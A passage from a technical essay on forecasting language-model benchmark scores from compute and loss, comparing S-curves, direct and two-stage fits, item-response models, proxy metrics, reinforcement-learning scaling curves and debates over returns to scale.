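where Q is the normalised score. They first considered an ordinary power law for the score, but that curve bends the same way throughout, while scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag curve upwards at low compute and flatten at high compute. Their formula produces an S-shape with only two constants. On a logarithmic compute axis it is steepest at a score of 1/e, or 37%, and approaches 1 more slowly than it leaves 0. Near the top, −ln Q is almost equal to 1 − Q, so the remaining error again falls as a power law in compute.

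This law suits a logarithmic loss axis, even though it doesn't include loss. If reducible loss R falls as C^(−a), then −ln Q is proportional to R^(α/a), so ln(−ln Q) is linear in ln R as well as in ln C.

### How far the curves diverge

Suppose one model has a normalised score of 40% and a reducible loss of 0.60 nats, and a second model, with ten times the compute, has a score of 60% and a reducible loss of 0.42 nats. The next table extrapolates six curves that pass through these two points. Two points are enough to fit each curve because the logistic curves are set to run from 0 to 1 and the exponential curve's ε is set to 1.

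| Curve | 100 times the compute | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in ln R | 80% | 100% | 120% | No limit |
| Logistic in ln R | 77% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Power law in −ln(score) | 75% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Straight line in loss | 74% | 84% | 91% | 107% |
| Logistic in loss | 73% | 80% | 84% | 91% |
| Exponential in loss | 80% | 97% | 112% | 156% |

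For the next tenfold increase in compute, the forecasts are within 7 points of one another. After two more tenfold increases, the two logistic curves alone are 10 points apart, although they go through the same data. The difference comes entirely from the choice of axis. With each tenfold increase, the odds on the curve in ln R grow by the same factor, while the odds on the curve in loss grow by a smaller factor each time because the loss is flattening.

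The exponential curve gives impossible scores because I gave it no ceiling; a real fit would adjust ε, b and γ together. But because the curve steepens, it is a risky choice for long forecasts of a single benchmark.

### Direct and two-stage fits compared

Krajewski and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these approaches. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, using five ratios of tokens to parameters. The training text was 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks of skills including science, common sense, trivia, mathematics and programming.

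For the main comparison, they fitted curves to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of larger ones. They predicted score directly from compute with two curves, the power law above and a broken power law, whose slope can change partway. When fitting the first, they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were noisy. In the two-stage fits, they predicted loss from compute and then converted it to accuracy with either a straight line or a logistic curve.

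| Method | Average relative error | Average error in points | Average R² on the runs in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.96% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.71% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 6.35% | 4.7 | 0.974 |

R² measures how closely a curve follows the data, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The broken power law followed the existing runs more closely than the simple one but predicted the larger runs slightly less well, as often happens when a curve has more constants. The difference between the two direct laws was small. In the paper's results for single benchmarks, each had the lower error in points on six of the 12.

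Krajewski and colleagues blame the poor two-stage results on compounding errors. A small error in the predicted loss carries into the predicted score, adding to any error in the curve from loss to score. They found that the link between loss and accuracy was itself strong, with an R² above 0.95 for most of the loss measures they tried.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether to take the logarithm of loss, because both second stages used loss L itself, one in a straight line (score = a + bL) and the other in a logistic curve. Neither matches the shape of the direct power law, so some of their extra error could come from the wrong curve rather than from having two stages. In the two-model example above, the difference in shape alone would put their forecasts about 1 to 2 points below the direct power law's at 6.7 times the second model's compute.

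A fairer test of Finnveden's axis would use a power law linking −ln Q to reducible loss as the second stage. On a fixed path, combining the two stages would then give the same form as the direct law, so any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from errors in measuring the loss or its floor. Krajewski and colleagues didn't run this test. Their result is good evidence that a forecaster with a consistent series of models can predict scores without using the loss, but it isn't evidence against a logarithmic loss axis.

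The 1.96% figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In the paper's results for each benchmark, the same power law has an average relative error of 4.7%. The largest errors are 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems, and 9.7% on GSM8K. The six multiple-choice tests alone average 1.9%, so the comparison with two-stage fits may be based mostly on such tests. However, a small miss can produce a large relative error when scores are low, and the LBPP forecasts were off by only 1.5 points.

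Krajewski and colleagues made three further tests of the direct law:

- **Different token ratios:** They replaced A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β, which is the Chinchilla formula without a floor. On runs with more compute or a higher ratio of tokens to parameters than any in the fit, the average error was 1.8 points.
- **An average score:** They applied the power law to the mean normalised score on ten benchmarks and predicted the larger runs with an average error of 1.2 points.
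- **Other training text:** They repeated the experiment with C4, a collection of web pages. The law still fitted well on eight benchmarks, but the models were close to chance on mathematics and code.

The researchers also tried a ceiling below 100%, to allow for faulty questions. On HellaSwag this cut the error from 3.0 points to 0.8, with a fitted ceiling of 0.91 on the normalised scale, or about 93% accuracy. The fitted ceiling was 0.78 on WinoGrande and 0.51 on WebQS, a test of factual questions. The researchers considered those two unlikely to be right, because the models in the fit were still far from a perfect score. Even the HellaSwag ceiling looks too low, although it improved the short forecast, since published scores for the strongest models are above 95%.

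### Sudden jumps

Using any of these curves means assuming that scores change gradually. But some of the GPT-3 scores that Finnveden used, such as those for arithmetic, were flat across several models and then rose steeply. A forecaster who had only the flat scores could not have predicted the rise by extending their trend.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way a test is scored can create sudden jumps in benchmark scores. Gadre and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the model must produce a sequence of tokens exactly. If the answer has ℓ tokens and the model's average loss on them is L, the chance of getting every token right is e^(−ℓL).

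| Average loss on the answer (nats) | One-token answer | Ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The model improves by the same amount in both columns, but its score on the ten-token task barely changes at first and then rises rapidly. The formula is a special case of Gadre and colleagues' error law, with ε and b both equal to 1 and γ equal to the answer length ℓ. Taking the logarithm of the score removes the jump, because ln(score) = −ℓL is linear in loss. This is one advantage of forecasting log pass rates, as OpenAI did.

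Allowing many attempts also makes early progress visible. Suppose one model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a better one solves it once in 1,000. Both almost certainly fail with one attempt, but with 1,000 attempts the first has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once and the second has a 63% chance.

The strict score may be the one that matters. A program with a single wrong token may not run, so forecasting when a model will write working programs requires forecasting the strict score. The smoother measure helps only if the forecaster can convert it to the strict score. For one long answer the conversion is e^(−ℓL), but a benchmark mixes answers of many lengths and usually accepts more than one correct solution.

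Another reply is that changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. Du and colleagues (2024) connect some of them to thresholds in the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) object more broadly in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, whose title contradicts the conclusion of Krajewski and colleagues.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues claim regular trends only for a fixed training mixture and only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Below that amount, they describe their fits as brittle. They also leave out runs near chance, which avoids the hardest part of the problem, predicting when a model will start to do better than guessing. Their results support forecasts for benchmarks on which small models already make progress. Gadre and colleagues' selection rule gives an idea of how many benchmarks this leaves out. Of their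 46 tasks, 29 failed the rule, though some of those would have passed with larger models.

A smooth average can also hide irregular trends on individual questions. OpenAI reported that performance on individual HumanEval problems sometimes got worse with scale, even though the overall trend was smooth. A curve for the whole benchmark can't predict which questions the next model will get right.

### Questions of differing difficulty

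Truong and colleagues start from the individual questions. They borrow item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

and the predicted benchmark score is the average over all the questions. In their data, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Each question therefore has its own logistic curve on a logarithmic compute axis, and the benchmark's curve is the average of them.

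The same steady progress can produce either a jump or a straight line. Suppose ability rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in compute and every question has a discrimination of 2. All the questions in one benchmark have a difficulty of 0, while those in another are split equally among difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Relative compute | Ability | Score, equal difficulty | Score, mixed difficulty |
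|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | −1 | 12% | 30% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 88% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 98% | 87% |

The first benchmark's score rises from near zero to near the maximum within a few steps. The second gains between 17 and 20 points per step, so a straight line fits it well. Averaging several benchmarks, as Finnveden did, adds to the mix of difficulties. This could be why straight lines fit his data reasonably well, and it suggests that they will stop fitting once only the hardest questions remain.

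The evidence comes from 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. The 37,682 questions came from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Truong and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulties using models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated each model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark. They used the probability a model gave to the correct option, which carries more information than just whether the model was right.

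They then used smaller models to predict which of two mixtures would lead to the better score at 1 billion parameters. On ARC-Easy, the ARC challenge set and MMLU, their method did about as well as the usual two-stage fit using the same probabilities. It did better on four others. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend, which the researchers attribute to the questions being too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models.

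HellaSwag is on this list even though Krajewski and colleagues found an almost perfect relation between loss and accuracy on it, because the two teams used the benchmark for different purposes. Krajewski's models covered a huge range of compute with the same training mixture, so their scores were far apart. Truong and colleagues had to rank models of the same size trained on different data, where the gaps can be small enough for noise to hide them. A benchmark can therefore be useless for choosing between datasets even if it is predictable enough for forecasting the effect of scale.

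The method can also predict performance on harder questions from performance on easier ones. Truong and colleagues estimated models' abilities from ARC-Easy and used them to predict the scaling curve on the ARC challenge set, and the prediction was close to the observed curve. This could help with benchmarks where small models are still near chance. However, estimating the difficulty of the hard questions requires answers from models that have already attempted them, so the difficulties are unknown for a new benchmark that no model can yet do.

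## When the same loss gives different scores

Any forecast that goes from loss to score relies on what Finnveden called his crucial assumption, that models with the same loss get the same score. Stated exactly, once a forecaster knows a model's loss on a given text, its number of parameters N, its training tokens D and its training recipe add nothing to the prediction:

expected score, given L, N, D and recipe = f(L)

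The fit assumes that a single curve, f, relates loss to score on each benchmark. This assumption would be wrong if two models with the same loss on the same text had scores that differed by more than chance. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a gap of 5 points would be hard to explain by chance. A consistent pattern, such as larger models always scoring higher than smaller ones at equal loss, would be stronger evidence.

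Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the assumption holds, because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Here are two invented models tested on a text that is 90% prose and 10% code:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on prose (nats) | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Loss on code (nats) | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Average loss (nats) | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The average losses are identical, but model B predicts code far better and would probably do better on a programming benchmark.

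A narrower version of the assumption applies only to models trained on the same mixture of text with the same tokeniser. This version is enough for a developer who wants to predict the next model in a series. Finnveden needed the broader version because he placed models from OpenAI and Google on one chart.

### Equal loss across model sizes

Kaplan and colleagues provided early evidence for the narrow version when they found that a model's loss on books and Wikipedia follows its loss on the web pages it was trained on. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that Kaplan's team looked only at those two kinds of text and treated the relation as a straight line. The finding also concerns losses, not benchmark scores.

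In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks, six in each language, and plotted the scores against training loss. The points from all three models fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, the 6-billion and 32-billion models had indistinguishable results on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions.

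A checkpoint from the middle of a training run has a higher loss than a model whose run was planned to end at that point, which was also a problem in Kaplan's experiments. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each with its own learning-rate schedule. The models' scores, plotted against loss, also largely fell on shared curves.

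On eight of the 12 benchmarks, the correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99. These figures measure how well a straight line in loss fits the scores. The team didn't compare that fit with a line in the logarithm of loss, so the result supports using loss to predict scores but doesn't show whether loss or its logarithm fits better.

Du and colleagues also took losses and scores from the published charts for Meta's first LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most of those points also fell on a shared curve, except those from the 65-billion-parameter model early in training. While its loss was above 1.8, that model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the original charts may have distorted these points, but they had no checkpoints to test this with.

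### Thresholds in the loss

The other four benchmarks were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Models of all three sizes scored at chance on these until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models with the same loss still got the same score, but a forecaster could not have predicted the rise from the flat part of the curve.

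Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother measures and still found a threshold, which is evidence against the argument that sudden jumps come from strict scoring. The measures were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this was because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning which answers were right. Their scores were no better than that of a model that always gives four options a probability of 0.25 each, which is (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75.

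A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. If the amount of data is fixed and L = E + (N₀/N)^α, a model reaches the threshold loss η when

N = N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

The required size depends heavily on the threshold. With a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.34, lowering the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 nats raises the required number of parameters by about 90%.

This is good evidence for the narrow version of the assumption, since text, tokeniser and design were the same throughout Du's experiments. Evidence on the broad version is mixed. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who found that lower perplexity doesn't always bring better few-shot performance when the training text changes. They also cite Tay and colleagues, who found that models with different designs can have the same loss but different scores after fine-tuning. Tay's finding matters less for forecasts of models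 that haven't been fine-tuned.

### How training data changes the relation

To see why the training text matters, it helps to look at how loss on one text predicts loss on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models on each of their six datasets, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested each model on the other datasets and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The relation had the form

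L₁ − E₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ is the loss on the training distribution and L₁ is the same model's loss on the other text. E₀ and E₁ are the lowest losses that models trained on that distribution could reach on each. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(L₁ − E₁) = ln K + κ × ln(L₀ − E₀)

This suits forecasts based on the logarithm of reducible loss, because a score that is linear or logistic in the logarithm of reducible loss on the benchmark's answers has the same form in the logarithm of reducible training loss, with the slope multiplied by κ. The fits also predicted models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the largest compute budget used for fitting.

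When κ is above 1, each further reduction in training loss brings a smaller gain on the other text. This happened when models trained on datasets with little or no code were tested on code. For benchmark answers, κ was often below 1, so the gains grew as training loss fell. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that the relevant text may be rare in the training data, so that only larger or longer-trained models learn it.

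E₁ matters at least as much as κ. It was often well above the loss a model could reach by training on the other text, even when the two mixtures looked similar. A model trained on web pages would therefore keep a higher loss on code than a model trained on code, however low its web loss fell, and you couldn't tell this from the web loss alone.

The team also compared models of the same size and token count trained on different datasets. The same formula linked their training losses, with κ between 0.88 and 1.13. Since κ multiplies the exponents of the scaling law, if one dataset had a compute exponent of 0.154, others would have exponents from 0.136 to 0.174. A tenfold increase in compute would remove between 27% and 33% of the reducible loss, depending on the dataset.

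In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) asked which training choices change the relation between a model's losses on different texts. When a model's loss on one text is plotted against its loss on another, all its checkpoints lie on a single curve. The team changed one training choice at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new checkpoints lay on the old curve or a new one. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints from public models and their own models of about 420 million parameters.

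| What changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Training text | Large |
| Tokeniser | Moderate |
| Network design (Llama or GPT compared with Mamba) | Slight |
| Model size | None visible |
| Length of text the model can read at once | None visible |
| Learning rate, schedule and weight decay | None visible |

The network design result is the most surprising, because Mamba isn't a transformer and processes text quite differently. Removing duplicates from The Pile dataset left models on the same curve, so changing the training text matters only if it changes the mix of content.

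These results agree with Du's. A forecaster can mostly ignore size and training length when comparing models trained on the same text, but if the training text differs, equal loss on web pages doesn't imply equal loss on the benchmark's answers. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on the ARC challenge set, yet its loss on the answers followed the formula as well as it did elsewhere.

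### Bits per byte

Differences between tokenisers also make losses per token hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000 nats, but the first model's tokeniser cuts the page into 1,000 tokens and the second's cuts it into 800. The first model's loss is then 2.0 nats per token and the second's is 2.5.

A byte is a fixed unit of computer storage, and most English letters take up one byte. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the tokeniser from the calculation:

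bits per byte = (nats per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

The 0.693 is ln 2, and dividing by it converts nats to bits. Both models have a loss of 0.72 bits per byte. Without the conversion to bits per byte, the gap between 2.0 and 2.5 would look like a real difference in quality, equivalent to about 87 times as much compute under Kaplan's compute law.

The conversion matters only when a chart includes models with different tokenisers. With a single tokeniser and test text, it multiplies every loss by the same number, which doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic axis. Part of the tokeniser effect that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found may come from such a change of units.

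The models also have to be tested on the same text, because a loss on web pages isn't comparable with a loss on code, even when both are measured in bits per byte. Du and colleagues recommend using a public test set and adjusting perplexity for vocabulary size. Their threshold of 2.2 nats holds only for their own tokeniser and text, so a forecaster can't apply it to other models' published losses.

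### Replacing general loss with expert solutions

If the problem is testing prediction on general text, an alternative is to use text closely related to the benchmark. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses worked solutions written by people or strong models. The model being tested reads each solution and gives probabilities for every next token, without writing anything itself. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right step in a written solution.

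The team calculated ten measures from those probabilities, including the ordinary loss, how often the expert's token is among the model's top five choices, and how uncertain the model is. They combined each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as counting rare ones more, which gave 80 proxy metrics. They tried these metrics on three kinds of prediction.

The study tested how well different proxies predicted the ranking of 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The models came from six base families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the actual order. Loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, reached 0.36. The best single proxy chosen on other benchmarks reached 0.54, and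 a weighted combination of all 80 proxies reached 0.81.

The broad assumption clearly fails here, although the test was a hard one for loss. After learning to predict text, the models had different kinds of further training, which can change their scores a lot without improving their predictions of web pages. Patel and colleagues also describe the baseline as loss over 10 million tokens. If they didn't adjust for the different tokenisers, the losses were in different units, which would explain some of the mismatch between loss and scores.

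**Choosing training data.** The team used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, for every pair among 25 datasets. The best of 80 proxy metrics was right more than 85% of the time, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times more compute to do as well. A developer who had to choose one metric in advance might do worse than the best of the 80.

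To forecast proxies later in training, the team used checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They first checked that the proxies follow a simple curve, a − bt^(−c), where t is the training step. Fits to the first 350,000 steps predicted the proxies at about four times the compute with an average error of 3% of their range.

They then fitted curves to benchmark scores from the first 80,000 steps and predicted the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. The loss forecast used an exponential curve in FineWeb loss, and the direct forecast used an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of training steps. The errors, in percentage points, were:

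| Benchmark | Best proxy | Loss | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC, challenge set | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

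For each benchmark, the team chose the proxy by fitting the early half of the 80,000 steps and seeing which metric best predicted the rest, so the choice didn't use the final scores.

The average error of the proxies is less than half that of either alternative. But each number in the table is a single forecast, and all come from one training run. The proxy beat the loss on seven of the ten benchmarks and also beat the direct fit on seven. If the proxy were only as good as the loss and the benchmarks were independent, it would win at least seven of ten about 17% of the time by luck. Patel and colleagues describe the proxy as comparable even where another method was best. That is generous for ARC-Easy, where the proxy's error was 4.9 points and the best method's was 0.1, and for OpenBookQA, where the errors were 6.9 and 0.0.

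The team also appear to have used the loss and the proxy measured at the final checkpoint. If so, their fits tested only how well the loss or proxy predicts the score, and a real forecast would have to predict the loss or proxy first. The direct fit needs only the number of steps.

The result doesn't count against a logarithmic loss axis either, because the loss forecast used the exponential curve from Gadre and colleagues. On HellaSwag, that curve fitted the early checkpoints well and then overshot. The test also follows one model as it trains for longer, so it can't show how well any of the methods would predict a larger model's performance.

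### When developers don't publish the loss

Proxy metrics require a model's token probabilities, and developers of the strongest models often publish neither these nor the loss, training compute or parameter count. But the models' benchmark scores are usually public, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built a measure of capability from such scores alone in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

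They collected results for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes trained in much the same way. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They then used principal component analysis to find a few weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first was roughly an overall average and captured nearly 80% of the variation. The next two emphasised reasoning and programming, and the three together captured about 97%.

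Within a family, the capability measure S was close to linear in the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × ln C + ν

The slope θ and the offset ν differ between families, but the log-odds of the score on a new benchmark are the same linear function of S for all of them. In an invented example, S rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute in two families, but at equal compute the second family's S is 0.5 lower because its training text is worse. The second family then needs about 3.2 times as much compute to reach the same score, so plotting scores against compute gives two separate curves. Plotting the scores against S puts both families on the same curve.

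Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks where a model acts as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They could place GPT-4 on the horizontal axis without knowing its compute. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve once they had enough models to fill in the gaps.

S plays the same role here as loss does in Finnveden's method, and it requires a similar assumption, that models with the same S should get the same score on the new benchmark. The assumption is safer in one respect, because S can have several components. It can therefore represent a model family trained mainly on code as strong in programming and average elsewhere, which a single loss can't do.

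The linear relation with compute is less firmly established. R² was above 0.9 within families, but Ruan and colleagues note that public families typically contain only three to five models. Almost any steadily rising series of three or four scores lies close to a straight line. S also describes existing models, so forecasting a future model still requires extending its family's line to a larger compute budget.

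### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's scores without lowering its loss on existing text, because the model is no longer learning to predict that text. Instead, the model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers therefore fit the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, to the logarithm of compute instead.

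Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, with an adjustable floor and ceiling.

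In their largest experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. Its upper limit was a pass rate of 0.645, and the measured rate levelled off near 0.65.

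They compared the S-shaped curve with a power law, A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the same points, the power law put the ceiling at 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645. The two formulas are almost the same at high compute, where the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B) in both. They differ in the middle of the curve, where most of the points were.

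The fitted B was 1.70, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds (the gain so far divided by the gain still to come) by about 50. The model goes from 2% to 98% of its total gain while compute grows a hundredfold. In the earlier example of a benchmark score improving with pretraining, each tenfold increase only tripled the odds.

The ceiling depends on the recipe. In an early version of the method, computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling. So a curve fitted to one recipe is of little use for predicting the results of another. Similarly, a curve that predicts score from loss may not hold when the training text changes.

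The held-back problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and gains on them didn't always carry over to outside benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on those benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-back problems was still rising.

### Straight line or S-curve

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on outside benchmarks. They compared Khatri's curve with a log-linear fit:

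R = R₀ + b × ln(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the total compute was nearly twice the amount covered by the fit.

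Over the first 200 steps the fits were often almost indistinguishable. For individual benchmarks, R² ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for the S-curve and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the straight line. The published constants for the fits to training steps show how the forecasts separate on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

| Training steps | Maths run, S-curve | Maths run, straight line | Maths and code run, S-curve | Maths and code run, straight line |
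|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34% | 34% | 45% | 47% |
| 350 | 36% | 38% | 46% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 38% | 52% | 46% | 79% |

Training stopped at 350 steps, so the last row is an extrapolation. By then the run on mathematics alone had followed the straight line more closely than the S-curve. The run that included code had levelled off, and the S-curve was a better fit for its scores on mathematics, planning and the overall average. Forecasts were generally less reliable for programming and planning benchmarks than for mathematics, and the average was steadier than any single benchmark.

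The maths run is weak evidence for a straight line, because the forecasts for AIME 2024 at 350 steps are only about 2 points apart. With 32 attempts at each problem, random variation in the answers alone could give a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. For the run with code, the forecasts are 9 points apart, so the levelling off is easier to see.

Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why both curves fit. In their simplified model, training mostly changes which existing strategies the AI uses, and both formulas then approximate its progress over a short stretch. The error grows roughly with the square of the range of success rates the fit covers. They say the error is below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points, but an example in their appendix with a 30-point range has error bounds of 4.9% for the S-curve and 1.75% for the straight line.

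The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible. Khatri's team trained for about 7,400 steps, long enough to see the pass rate flatten, while Cheng's fits stopped at 200. The two studies also compared the S-curve with different alternatives, a power law in one case and a straight line in the other. For a forecast at up to twice the compute, the choice between a line and an S-curve may make a difference of only a few points, as in the maths run, or nearly ten, as in the run with code. In both of Cheng's runs, it was hard to tell from the first 200 steps how large the difference would be.

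## What a straight line assumes about returns to scale

Anyone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic axis assumes steady returns, meaning that multiplying an input by a given factor always produces the same gain. In Kaplan's compute law, the gain is a percentage of the loss. One per cent more compute lowers the loss by about 0.05%, and ten times as much lowers it by 11%, whatever the size of the model. In a log-linear fit, the gain is a number of points, such as the 9.4 points per tenfold increase in compute in the earlier two-model example.

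Steady returns per multiplication imply falling returns per unit. If the score is s = c + m log₁₀ C, then

ds/dC = m / (2.303 × C)

so the gain from one more operation falls as 1/C. On the 9.4-point line, one more point always takes 28% more compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is an extra 2.8 × 10²³. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it is a hundred times as much.

Economists use a similar phrase, "constant returns to scale", when doubling every input doubles the output, as when a bakery doubles its ovens, staff and flour and bakes twice as many loaves. Language models fall far short of this on the usual measures. If we treat the reciprocal of the loss as the output, doubling the compute raises output by 3.5% under Kaplan's law. On the 9.4-point line, doubling the compute adds 2.8 points, which would double a model's score only if it started at 2.8%.

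### Ord's case that the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have misread the straight lines as good news. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss and rearranges Kaplan's laws to show the resources needed for a given accuracy. The compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Ord points out that computer scientists rarely encounter powers above 3 and would seldom call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this fast. Benchmark scores that rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute imply even worse returns, because the compute required grows exponentially with the score.

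Ord also blames the charts. The line in Kaplan's plot of loss against compute runs from one corner to the other because of the axis limits the software set. Along that line, compute grows about a millionfold while the loss halves. By Ord's figures, successive GPT models also needed large increases in compute, with GPT-3 and GPT-4 each taking about 70 times as much as the model before.

The arithmetic is right, but the millionfold figure depends on treating the irreducible loss as something a better model should remove. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, and about 50 times with the refitted exponent of 0.178. Ord argues that the Chinchilla results make the picture worse, since their loss curve flattens on logarithmic axes. But if the fitted floor is roughly right, the flattening mostly reflects the unpredictability of text.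 Returns diminish on either measure, but needing 50 times as much compute rather than a million times would lead to a very different conclusion about whether the next halving is feasible.

Another reply is that nobody buys loss or benchmark points. Ord accepts that financial returns could rise very quickly with quality, and that if they rose faster than compute, a few companies would each invest as much as they could. On the 9.4-point line, value must double with every 2.8 points to keep pace with compute. That seems unlikely in the middle of most benchmarks, but more plausible where a small improvement makes a system reliable enough to use unsupervised. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more extreme case, in which a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't. The post leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

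The dispute came up again in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). Ben West pointed to charts from OpenAI showing its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year, and read them as a claim that value grows exponentially too. Ord replied that this would mean an exponent of almost exactly 1 between compute and revenue, which he found hard to believe for something so messy. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. The charts are consistent with both explanations. For a benchmark forecaster, the question matters mainly because it affects how much compute developers will be willing to pay for, and it doesn't affect the slope of the line.

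### Why an exponent might stay constant

A power law has no characteristic scale. If L = kC^(−a), then

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^(−a)

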